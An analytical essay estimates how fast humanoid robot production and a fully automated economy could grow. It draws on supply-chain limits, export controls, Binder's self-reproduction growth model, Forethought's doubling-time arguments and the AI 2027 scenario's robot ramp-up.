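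American robot makers have fewer existing suppliers to draw on. Musk said that Optimus has no existing supply chain, while Chinese competitors can get actuators and precision motors from suppliers to the smartphone industry, according to The Next Web. But Figure's *BotQ* says the company's suppliers can easily scale to 100,000 robots, or 3 million actuators, over four years. If Figure started at one robot an hour around the clock and grew production tenfold a year, it would pass a rate of 100,000 a year in about 13 months.

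#### Screws and faster ways to make parts

Planetary roller screws turn a motor's rotation into the straight-line motion that moves a robot's legs. Optimus has four in its calves, and each screw costs $1,350 to $2,700, according to Impact Lab's *The Hidden Hardware Powering the Humanoid Revolution* (2025). Those four would cost $5,400 to $10,800, while Todd expects a whole robot to cost about $10,000 once production has grown a thousandfold, and less after that. Beite, a Shanghai company that used to make car parts, has announced a 1.85 billion yuan plant to make the screws.

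Impact Lab also reports that the world market for these screws is worth $1.8 billion. At the prices it gives, that would buy 670,000 to 1.3 million screws, enough for 170,000 to 330,000 robots with four each, well below Denain and Rivière's ceiling of 1.5 million. This estimate is rough because industrial screws vary in price, but roller screws could limit robot production as much as reducers.

Precision parts limit robot production partly because manufacturers shape them by slowly removing metal. Global Times' *Chinese scientists achieve major breakthrough in precision machining research* reports that grinding the ball screws in humanoid joints is slow and expensive. It describes research into turning the screws on a lathe instead, but that research is still at the laboratory stage.

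The German supplier Schaeffler plans to make strain wave reducers in Germany from 2027 by pressing the metal into shape in seconds, according to Factor Automotor's *Schaeffler desarrolla componentes para robots humanoides a bajo costo*. Schaeffler says this uses up to 75% less material and cuts production costs by 25%. For a ramp-up, the speed matters more than the savings. If a press can replace many slow cutting machines, reducer makers could expand without ordering ten times as many machine tools. Pressing will help less if assembly and testing, which the parts still need, limit output.

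### Export controls and import bans

Chinese export restrictions could cause a magnet shortage long before world supply becomes the limit. Adamas estimates that 10,000 humanoids use over 30 tonnes of magnets, or about 3 kg each, so 500,000 humanoids would need roughly 1,500 tonnes. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* puts demand from electric and hybrid vehicles at more than 60,000 tonnes in 2025. Robot makers could easily outbid carmakers for a few per cent of that if China allows the exports.

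China began requiring export licences in April 2025 for seven rare earth elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. That October it adopted much wider controls, which also covered lithium battery technology, and then suspended them for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The current trade truce with the United States expires the same day, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

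The original licensing rules have stayed in force. *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, 2026) reports that they were largely unchanged after the two presidents met in May. If production is growing 10x a year, a robot maker that loses two months waiting for a licence falls about a third below its planned output.

The United States has restricted imports of some robots. On July 28, 2026, its communications regulator added foreign-produced advanced robots to a list of equipment that it will not authorize, citing risks to supply chains and cybersecurity (FCC 2026). The list covers humanoids, quadrupeds and other mobile ground robots, but not fixed industrial arms. Companies can still import models that already have authorization, and the Department of War can exempt others.

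The rule also affects robots assembled in America. *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices* (Allen, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a robot counts as foreign-produced if American components make up 65% or less of the total cost of its components. J.P. Morgan estimates that reducers and roller screws account for about 33% of the cost of a typical humanoid's parts. An American company that imported only those would use nearly all of its foreign allowance, and would have to buy almost every motor, sensor and battery in America.

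That would be expensive, since building the same robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much in the United States as in China, according to SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*. Thexarticle also reports that even parts labelled as American rely heavily on Chinese parts and materials. The exemptions may soften the effect. Allen and colleagues report that the government granted 17 in roughly the first three months of a similar ban on routers, though applicants must submit a plan for moving production to the United States. Chinese factories can still expand under the ban, but it makes it much harder for the world's robot makers to share one supply chain, which is their main advantage over the aircraft makers of 1942.

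### What output could reach by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the limits on factories and parts to estimate output after a demand shock at the end of 2027. Their starting point of 200,000 humanoids a year looks about right. If shipments reach 54,000 in 2026 and grow 3.4x again, makers will ship about 184,000 in 2027.

Much of 2028 would go into building capacity, leaving only about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030. The last column below shows how fast production would have to grow after 2028 if it kept growing at the earlier 2.5x a year during 2028, reaching 500,000.

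| Annualized humanoid production at the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's view | Average multiplier, 2028–2030 | Multiplier needed in 2029 and 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | 2.0x–2.5x | 1.7x–2.4x |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively | 2.9x–3.7x | 3.2x–4.5x |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well | more than 4.2x | more than 5.5x |
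| 200 million | Not in their range | 10x | 20x |

With tenfold annual growth, production would reach 13 times a level that they already think would take unusual luck to reach. Reducers account for most of the gap. They expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could rise 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock. Even a 30-fold rise over the five years from 2025 would average only 2.0x a year. Humanoid production can grow faster than reducer output for a while by taking a growing share of the supply, but once humanoids use most of the world's reducers, it can't grow much faster than reducer output.

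The limits are looser for simpler robots. Denain and Rivière's central estimate for quadrupeds is production of 8 to 15 million a year by the end of 2030, which means growth of about 2.5x to 3.1x a year from the 500,000 they assume for the end of 2027. Drone production can increase faster because it doesn't need purpose-built factories, but they think reaching a billion a year by the end of 2030 would be hard, mainly because of propellers. That would take growth of a little over 3x a year.

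## How fast automated industry could copy itself

A small industry, such as Ukraine's drone makers, can grow much faster than the economy around it by buying what it needs from outside suppliers. A whole economy has no outside suppliers, so to grow tenfold in a year it would have to make ten times as much steel, electricity and machinery, starting with the steelworks, power stations and machine tools it already has.

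Five years of tenfold annual growth would take robot makers from the first situation almost to the second. The table starts with the 16,000 humanoids of 2025, at $30,000 each, and compares the total value with world output of roughly $115 trillion a year.

| Years of tenfold growth | Robots a year | Value at $30,000 each | Share of present world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | $0.5 billion | 0.0004% |
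| 1 | 160,000 | $4.8 billion | 0.004% |
| 2 | 1.6 million | $48 billion | 0.04% |
| 3 | 16 million | $480 billion | 0.4% |
| 4 | 160 million | $4.8 trillion | 4% |
| 5 | 1.6 billion | $48 trillion | 42% |

If robot production grew tenfold a year, robots would stay below half a percent of world output for three years, so the economy as a whole would hardly have to grow to supply their makers. In the fifth year, robot makers would add $43 trillion to their annual output, more than the American economy produces in a year.

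Falling prices would make the total much smaller. If cost fell 20% with each doubling of production, the fifth year's robots would cost about $740 each and be worth $1.2 trillion in total, or 1% of world output. But $740 is very low for an 80 kg machine with around 20 precision gearboxes, so the cost would probably stop falling before then. At the rates Lafond and colleagues estimated for wartime unit costs and contract prices, each robot would cost about $7,000 to $12,000, and the total would be $11 trillion to $20 trillion. Whatever their price, the robots together would weigh nearly as much as the cars produced in a year.

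### How fast whole economies have grown

American airframe production, measured by weight, rose 45-fold between 1940 and 1944. Over the same four years, total American industrial production rose only 1.9-fold, or 17% a year, according to FRED's *Production*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Growth was fastest in 1941, at 26%.

Raw material output grew even more slowly. Moore (1944), in *The Decline in the Rate of Growth of Industrial Materials Output*, found that output of industrial materials rose 15% in 1940, 17% in 1941 and not at all in 1942. Yet in 1942 tank production grew 6.2x and combat aircraft production 2.7x. Much of the material for these weapons would probably otherwise have gone into civilian products.

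China reported faster growth during the Great Leap Forward, its attempt to industrialize within a few years. Time's *OUTPUT RISE IN RED CHINA LEADS* cites a United Nations survey that put the rise in industrial and agricultural output at 65% in 1958, which is growth of 1.65x, compared with the 10x considered here. Even that figure was inflated. Time's *Red China* reports that the government later admitted it had vastly inflated its figures for that year.

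Chinese industry in the early 1980s is a more reliable example, in which a small sector grew far faster than industry as a whole. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Indices of Gross Industrial Output Value* imply that output from individually owned industry grew about ninefold between 1980 and 1983. All Chinese industry grew by 25% in those three years.

Growth of the world economy has sped up over the long run. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides history into periods of steady exponential growth. In his preferred model, world output doubled every 224,000 years when people hunted and every 909 years when they farmed, and it will double every 6.3 years once industry fully takes over. (The actual doubling time when he wrote was about 15 years. In the model, this is because the change to industry was unfinished.) If the next jump were as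 large as the earlier ones, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, compared with every 16 weeks for tenfold growth a year.

This forecast is very weak. It rests on three earlier jumps, one of which is measured by comparing the growth of animal brains with the growth of human populations. Hanson's other model fits the data almost as well and gives a next doubling time of 18 days to four years. When he used the size of earlier growth periods to date the next jump, his preferred model put it in 1976 or 1996, both of which had already passed. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess, but gives no strong reason to expect growth periods to follow any pattern.

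Hanson also observes that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. Very rarely, a fast-growing process changes the economy so much that all of it speeds up. Machines that can do all the work of making more machines might be such a process.

### Binder's self-reproduction rate

In a 2026 series that begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast such an economy could grow. He starts with the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. He adds other government data on the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how quickly they wear out. He then replaces all human workers with robots and computers, which the economy also has to make. He assumes that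 nobody consumes anything and that all spare output goes into new capital, and finds the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together. This is called the self-reproduction rate, or von Neumann growth rate.

The idea is easiest to see in an economy with only one product, a machine that makes more machines:

*g* = (1 − *a* − *δb*) / *b*

Here *a* is the output used up as inputs for each dollar of output, *b* is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, and *δ* is the share of capital that wears out in a year. Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.7 and *δ* is 0.1. Of every dollar of output, 50 cents goes to inputs and 7 cents to replacing worn-out machines. The remaining 43 cents buys new machines. Each dollar of yearly output needs 70 cents of machines, so the economy grows at 0.43/0.7, or 0.61 per year.

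Binder's version has 398 industries plus robots and computing, so *a*, *b* and *δb* become tables, and *g* is the highest growth rate at which some mix of industries can supply everything they all need. The growth rates are continuous, so 0.61 means 1.84x a year.

| Assumptions | Self-reproduction rate, per year | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods and operating hours | 0.56 | 1.8x | 15 months |
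| Present methods, running day and night with normal downtime | 0.79 | 2.2x | 10.5 months |
| Present methods, no downtime at all | 1.26 | 3.5x | 6.6 months |
| Day and night, with costlier mining and construction delays | 0.59 | 1.8x | 14 months |
| The same, with some output going to consumption | 0.32 | 1.4x | 26 months |
| Better-chosen existing methods | 1 to 2 | 2.7x to 7.4x | 4 to 8 months |
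| Tenfold growth a year | 2.30 | 10x | 3.6 months |

With present methods, the economy would expand by only 3.5x a year even if factories ran nonstop. *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports similar results for other rich countries, so the limit does not seem to be specific to American industry.

Robots make up only 1.4% of the fastest-growing economy's output and data centers 0.5%, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. The robots' share is small because a robot repays its cost quickly. A $30,000 robot that worked almost nonstop would do about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour, enough to pay for itself in six weeks.

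Growth would slow substantially if robot bodies and computing were ten times as expensive, according to the figures in Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The growth rate for factories running day and night would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time would rise from 10.5 months to 18. Binder nevertheless says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate significantly.

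Binder finds that poorer metal ores would barely slow growth, but fuel is a bigger problem. Expanding the economy fourfold would largely exhaust the world's oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran on solar panels and batteries instead, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45, or to 0.50 with nuclear power. Neither figure includes construction delays. The solar figure also assumes four hours of battery storage, which is too little for factories that run all night. The 0.59 in the table assumes that mining and fuel costs double, so it is optimistic for an economy that has given up fossil fuels.

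People would also want to consume some of the output. They now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, which means growing to about 1.5 times its size each year. That is faster than American industry grew in any year of the Second World War, but at that rate tenfold growth would take five and a half years.

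### Better-chosen existing methods

Companies chose their present methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. Binder argues that an automated economy would use different methods and grow considerably faster. A mine without human workers needs no offices, payroll department or driver's cabs in its trucks. Dropping these would bring the self-reproduction rate to about 0.88, even after allowing for short construction delays.

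Machines would not need to last as long, either. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine built to last that long would be a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life. Building cheaper machines that wore out sooner would be a better use of materials.

Binder also considers returning to older production methods. Since 1947, American factories have raised output per worker mostly by giving each worker more machinery, which has also raised the capital used per unit of output. With labor treated as free, the self-reproduction rate of American industry has more than halved since then. If robots made labor cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery.

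To estimate the gain, he used a program to pick the cheapest method for each of 97 comparable goods from tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. This gain, combined with those from dropping the offices, making cheaper machines and managing factories better, gave rates of 1.69 to 1.84 per year, or growth of 5.4x to 6.3x a year. His central range of 1 to 2 per year reflects how uncertain each of these gains is.

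At the top of that range, the whole economy would grow 7.4x a year, which is fairly close to tenfold. Growing this fast would require no new technology beyond AI and robots that can do every job in industry. But this growth rate still assumes that people consume nothing and that the economy already has the right mix of industries.

### Construction delays

Slow construction holds back a whole economy as well as robot makers. Binder shows how much with a simple model in which capital would grow at a rate *r* if it were ready for use immediately. If it takes *L* years to enter service, the growth rate *g* satisfies

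*g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*)

Machines entering service today come from materials committed *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(*gL*). With *r* = 0.79 and a half-year delay, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.59 per year, almost the same as the 0.58 from Binder's full model.

The formula can also be turned around to find the *r* that tenfold growth would require, which is 2.30 × 10^*L*.

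| Average delay | Value of *r* needed for tenfold growth a year | Compared with 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 2.9 times |
| 3 months | 4.1 | 5.2 times |
| 6 months | 7.3 | 9.2 times |
| 1 year | 23 | 29 times |

*The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that most factories take one to two years to build. Because builders use materials gradually, the average delay between using materials and finishing the factory is about half that, or six months to a year. To grow tenfold a year with those delays, capital would have to produce new capital 9 to 29 times as fast as it can with present methods.

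Better machines cannot easily make up for slow construction. With a one-year delay, raising *r* from 2 to 4 increases the growth rate only from 0.85 to 1.20 per year. Shortening the delay to three months, with *r* still at 2, would increase the growth rate slightly more.

### Starting from today's economy

The self-reproduction rate applies to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings, while today's makes mostly consumer goods and services. Binder modelled the transition with a simplified set of 71 industries and a hypothetical planner who invests for the fastest long-run growth.

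Production of machinery and metals doubles within months in this model, because the economy makes so little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy is much slower. It is already a large industry, and power stations need a lot of capital. If people's consumption stays at its present level and new capital is ready immediately, output from electricity and other utilities rises as follows:

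| Time for utility output to reach | Present operating hours | Running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times its present level | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

A half-year construction delay lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 years to about four. With a one-year delay and 30% of output invested, it takes almost seven years.

Robot numbers rise much faster. If factories run day and night, the model has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. The early numbers roughly match Denain and Rivière's range for 2030. If the robot population starts from the roughly 75,000 humanoids that makers will probably have built by the end of 2026, it about quadruples each year for four years and then about doubles each year.

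Even in an economy where machines can do every job and a planner directs all investment, the robot population does not grow tenfold a year for several years. This is partly because the planner has no use for that many robots until there are enough factories and power stations for them to work in. A government that wanted robots above everything else could build more of them at first, but growth would be slower later.

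The planner's economy also saves far more than real ones do. With consumption fixed, investment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for that long.

### Forethought's doubling times

*The industrial explosion* uses much simpler arithmetic to arrive at a doubling time of about a year. Its two estimates both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run the machines.

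One essay estimates the doubling time by comparing manufacturers' output with their physical capital. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital, though the essay gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip. At that pace, they would need about two years to make as much capital as they already have. The essay argues that AI management could cut this by a factor of 2 to 4, and that the savings from working day and night would outweigh the cost of labor, so the doubling time would be a year or less. The arithmetic is rough because it leaves out compounding, which alone would shorten two years to 1.4, and the replacement of worn-out machines, which would lengthen the time again.

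The other estimate is based on how long a robot takes to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If the maker normally spreads that cost over ten years and the robot population doubles in one year, each robot's share becomes ten times as large. The essay therefore raises its estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years, then lowers it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

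This agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems, because the essay credits the factory estimate to a suggestion from Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who worked on an earlier version of Binder's project. The essay's appendix also concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", longer than the one year given in the main text.

Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. If the cost per robot halves, the same factories can make twice as many robots, and the growth rate doubles. Based on experience curves in other industries, Forethought expects the cost to halve after every one to five doublings of the robot population.

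Under that assumption, tenfold annual growth could arrive soon. Suppose robots start with a doubling time of one year, and their growth rate doubles smoothly with every three doublings of their number. After about three years, there would be 37 times as many robots, and their number would be growing tenfold a year. Reaching that rate would take about one year if the growth rate doubled with every doubling of their number, and about five years if it doubled with every five doublings.

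In the three-doubling case, the same formula makes the number of robots infinite 1.3 years after growth reaches tenfold a year, so it must fail by then and could easily fail earlier. Lafond and colleagues' wartime estimates for unit cost and contract prices imply that practice alone would take about 10 to 17 doublings to halve costs. At 10 doublings, tenfold growth would be ten years away. The essay also warns that some other kind of machine or building might get cheaper more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

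### Energy payback

A reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that solar panels set a lower limit on the doubling time. A self-copying factory that runs on solar power has to make the panels for its copy, and its existing panels need time to collect the energy for that, called the energy payback time. If this is *E* years, the continuous growth rate cannot exceed 1/*E*, even if all the panels' energy goes into making more panels.

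An energy payback time of one year limits growth to 2.7x a year, and tenfold growth requires a payback time of about five months. In Binder's tables, today's solar panels have a payback time of 1.6 years when their whole supply chain runs on electricity, which limits growth to 1.9x a year. Fossil fuel power has a payback time of about a month, so it could support much faster growth until the climate damage became intolerable.

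Another reader replied that nothing in physics requires a solar power system to take a year to generate the energy used to build it, and pointed out that duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a day or two. Binder designed a system to see how short that time could be. Its panels are thin plastic films that unroll onto the ground like the sheeting farmers use, and last only a year. With iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometer power line, the system generates the energy used to build it in about ten days. With factories and delays included, the output of such systems could double every 16 days at best.

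This limit applies only to energy, and making robots or chips could be much slower. The design also needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale and a battery catalyst that has worked for only hundreds of hours. But judging by this design, today's payback time seems to result from building panels to last 25 years, which an economy growing this fast would have no reason to do.

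Such growth would soon run out of land for solar panels. By Binder's figures, covering all the world's land with these panels would supply about 330 times as much power as the world uses now. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy growing tenfold a year would need that much power in two and a half years. Tenfold growth in humanoids alone could last longer. At one kilowatt each, the 1.6 billion robots made in the fifth year of the earlier example would use about 9% as much power as the world uses now.

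### How fast living things double

*The industrial explosion* uses animals to estimate how fast robots could ultimately copy themselves. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks in good conditions, so the paper suggests a minimum doubling time of days or weeks for robots. A robot population growing tenfold a year would double more slowly than a rat population in those conditions.

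Readers disagreed about what the comparison proves. One commenter under the essay argued that there is no reason to expect evolution to have found the fastest possible design, so a superintelligent AI could probably design something faster. However, flies and rats eat food that other organisms make, much as a small industry buys its parts from a large economy, so their doubling times are weak evidence of how fast an economy could copy all of itself. Duckweed is a fairer comparison because it builds itself from sunlight, air, water and minerals, but it does not have to make steel or computer chips.

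### Objections to full automation

#### Computer chips

Some readers of Binder's series doubted that makers of the most advanced chips could double their output every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, though he accepted that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in his tables. An input can be hard to supply even if it makes up a small share of the cost. Reducers, for example, are also a small part of the economy but could still hold back humanoid production.

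The number of chips needed is very uncertain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that one $425,000 server can replace more than a hundred workers. This assumption is based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. If replacing each worker took a hundred times more computing power than assumed, the servers would cost over $300,000 per worker, ten times the assumed price of a robot body. Falling computing costs would reduce this problem, but perhaps not before the boom began.

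#### Consumer demand

Another reader asked who would buy all these products, since people do not want a new car every other day. The reply was that automated factories would mostly buy from one another, and their owners could keep expanding to compete for wealth or military power. *The AI Industrial Explosion* imagines two equally large countries whose economies could grow at 0.80 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years.

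Ordinary consumers could also absorb a lot of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times the world's present physical output. Reaching that level would take over three years if output doubled every year, or a little over one year if it grew tenfold a year. If the whole economy kept growing tenfold a year for several years, most of the output would therefore have to serve some other purpose, such as an arms race.

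#### Tasks that machines cannot do

Many economists expect the tasks that still need humans to hold growth back. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links, since output depends on the slowest parts of production as well as the fastest. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, output in their model is 4% higher by 2040, and the first detectable signs of a growth explosion appear after 2100. One debater in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out that earlier transformative technologies did not cause explosive growth.

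Part of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether full automation will happen, rather than what would follow from it. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that growth accelerates in basic growth models if machines take over all labor, but that other bottlenecks may exist.

Binder thinks a few unautomated tasks would do little to slow growth. If humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. By then, he expects, AI would probably have learned the last tasks. This argument supports his own forecast better than it supports tenfold growth. An economy that doubles every year takes more than four years to grow 20-fold, while one that grows tenfold a year takes 16 months. In those 16 months, nearly all workers would have to move into the remaining jobs, some of which might need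 years of training.

#### Regulation

Governments could also slow or forbid the expansion. Binder expects regulation to delay it but doubts that regulation could stop it everywhere. He argues that if one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state, and if one country gave them up, a rival would soon have a much larger industrial base. This argument is more convincing for bans than for ordinary delays. In Binder's calculations of growth with better-chosen methods, the case with the shortest delays assumes that permits and inspections take no time. If permits raised the average construction delay from three months to nine, capital would have to reproduce itself more than three times as fast to achieve tenfold growth a year.

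The input-output tables do not measure competition between countries, which may be a strong reason to allow rapid growth. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

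## Whether advanced AI would make the ramp-up faster

Humans planned and managed every ramp-up on record. Some forecasters therefore treat history as only a lower bound on how fast robot production could grow with superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all thinking tasks). One reply to Todd's post on LessWrong put the lower bound at perhaps five times wartime speed. Kokotajlo saw no way to set an upper bound because he takes speculative nanotechnology seriously.

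### Why AI might beat the record

Kokotajlo expects a superintelligent AI to need far less practice than a human company. He imagines it studying two decades of data from Tesla, Boston Dynamics, Ford, General Motors and SpaceX, along with the blueprints of today's humanoids. Within a week it might produce a plan for refitting existing factories. Better planning might have prevented some of the mistakes that delayed past ramp-ups, such as the choice of equipment for the Army's shell plant in Mesquite.

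But manufacturers leave much of what they know unwritten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine Asterisk, Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra disagree about how much this matters. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, replies that companies will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. However, trial and error on real machines takes up time that Kokotajlo hoped to save.

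AI could also coordinate people. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superintelligent AIs tell each worker by phone which part to install where, and track every supplier's progress. In the Second World War, better coordination would have let factories build more planes from the available aluminum, but it would not have increased the aluminum supply.

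In the same scenario, the American and Chinese governments create special economic zones and waive the usual red tape in them. Kokotajlo suggested on LessWrong that an AI might persuade them to do this. Government support can matter a lot, which may help explain why companies build factories so much faster in China than elsewhere. But governments can also add obstacles, such as American restrictions on foreign-produced robots.

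The main evidence for a large speed-up is that some human organisations already work much faster than others. Kokotajlo had the impression that SpaceX moves about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. He reasoned that a superintelligence should outdo Elon Musk by at least as much as Musk outdoes a typical competitor. *AI 2027* also cites a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Musk built one of the world's largest data centers in about a tenth of the normal time. Kokotajlo and colleagues are very sceptical of this remark, and would have projected much faster growth if they had fully believed it.

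Musk has missed his targets for Optimus, however, which suggests that a project's speed depends at least as much on the product as on the manager. A data center is mostly a building full of equipment that other companies already make, while the parts of Optimus are new to mass production.

### Converting the estimates

Kokotajlo guessed that the AI's plan would take six months to carry out and bring production to about a million robots a year. He also guessed that annual production would reach a billion robots within about a year of superintelligence. Elsewhere he has spoken of superintelligent systems creating a robot economy in months, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*.

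In *How quickly could robots scale up*, Todd guessed that superintelligence could make the ramp-up 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history. Converting this guess into a growth rate requires a historical baseline. The table uses 20 to 30 years, Todd's long end for an ordinary path from 10,000 robots a year to a billion.

| Estimate | Rise in annual production | Time | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
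|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, first six months | 10,000 to 1 million | 6 months | 10,000x | 27 days |
| Kokotajlo, whole first year | 10,000 to 1 billion | 1 year | 100,000x | 22 days |
| Todd, 10 times faster | 10,000 to 1 billion | 2 to 3 years | 46x to 316x | 1.4 to 2.2 months |
| Tenfold growth a year | 10,000 to 1 billion | 5 years | 10x | 3.6 months |
| Todd, 2 times faster | 10,000 to 1 billion | 10 to 15 years | 2.2x to 3.2x | 7 to 11 months |

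Kokotajlo's two guesses imply that production would rise a hundredfold in the first half of the year and a thousandfold in the second. If superintelligence came later, less growth would be needed. For example, if factories were already making 200,000 humanoids a year when it arrived, reaching a billion would take a 5,000-fold rise.

Todd's range is so wide that it includes both tenfold growth and growth slower than humanoid makers' current rate. Applying the speed-up to actual records is more informative. Running a ramp-up *s* times as fast multiplies its continuous growth rate by *s*, which raises its annual multiplier to the power *s*.

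| Record | Actual annual multiplier | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | Speed-up needed for tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American tanks, 1940–43 | 4.5x | 20x | 1,800x | 1.5 |
| American airframes by weight, 1940–44 | 2.6x | 6.7x | 120x | 2.4 |
| Tesla cars, 2015–20 | 1.6x | 2.5x | 10x | 5 |
| A large company growing steadily | 1.3x | 1.7x | 3.7x | 8.8 |

To increase production tenfold in one year, AI would need to run something like the wartime aircraft program 2.4 times as fast, which seems like a modest speedup for a superintelligence.

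Sustaining such growth for several years would be much harder, because a faster ramp-up also slows down sooner. At five times the speed, the 45-fold wartime rise in airframe production would have taken less than ten months, and then production would have fallen. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion requires a 100,000-fold rise. AI would therefore have to prevent the shortages that slowed wartime production, as well as speed up the ramp-up.

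### Robot production in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* bases its industrial ramp-up on the conversion of American industry in the Second World War, but assumes it happens about five times as fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a reasonable guess and say they are very uncertain. In their scenario, companies convert existing factories to make robots, the robots help build better factories, and those factories make better robots.

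In one of the scenario's two endings, the special economic zones make a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. In the other, a fictional AI company starts buying car factories in February 2028, and forecasters in the story expect production to reach a million robots a month by the middle of that year. The total includes self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids, at least in the second ending.

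Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting 10% of America's car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, or about one robot for each car the factories used to make. That ratio is much lower than Todd's nine robots per car, and close to what Denain and Rivière's figures for floor space imply. At that ratio, making a million robots a month would take the capacity of every car factory in the country, and refitting even one plant usually takes six months or more.

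If all the robots in the scenario were humanoids, production would have to grow about 9x a year from its run rate in the third quarter of 2026, about 64,000 a year, to reach a million a month by the end of 2028, or about 16x a year to get there by the middle of 2028. A million a month is somewhat more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030 with ordinary human engineers and managers.

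Growth in the scenario is slower once the robot economy is large. The zones would double their output in about a year on their own, and they grow faster only because they can buy from the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues say economic growth in the story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Since they start from an economy that doubles every twenty years, this means doubling every 7.6 months, or tripling each year.

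One argument for the one-year doubling time compares a factory's weight with the weight of what it makes in a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year, and an estimate based on the weight of the Empire State Building puts the plant itself at well under a million tons. The comparison leaves out the steelworks and parts suppliers, which the zones would also have to copy.

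#### Later revisions

Kokotajlo and colleagues have since changed their dates more than once. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier model. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that by July 2026 he expected full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. These revisions affect when a robot boom might start but don't change how fast production would grow once it did.

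The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, has slower growth by design. It recommends that governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and negotiate limits on robot production. In the scenario, world output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 1.7x a year. Rodriguez and Cox report that countries in the scenario cap their growth at one doubling a year. A small robot industry could grow tenfold a year under such a cap for a while, but a large one could not.

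### AI-directed human labor

AI could raise production before robots are good enough to replace people. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes a stage of AI-directed human labor, in which manual workers carry phones or wear sensors and AI advises each of them in real time. AI would also use the data from these devices to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. The forum version of the paper estimates that physical output would rise about tenfold, possibly within a few years.

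| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2x | A firm's very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker |
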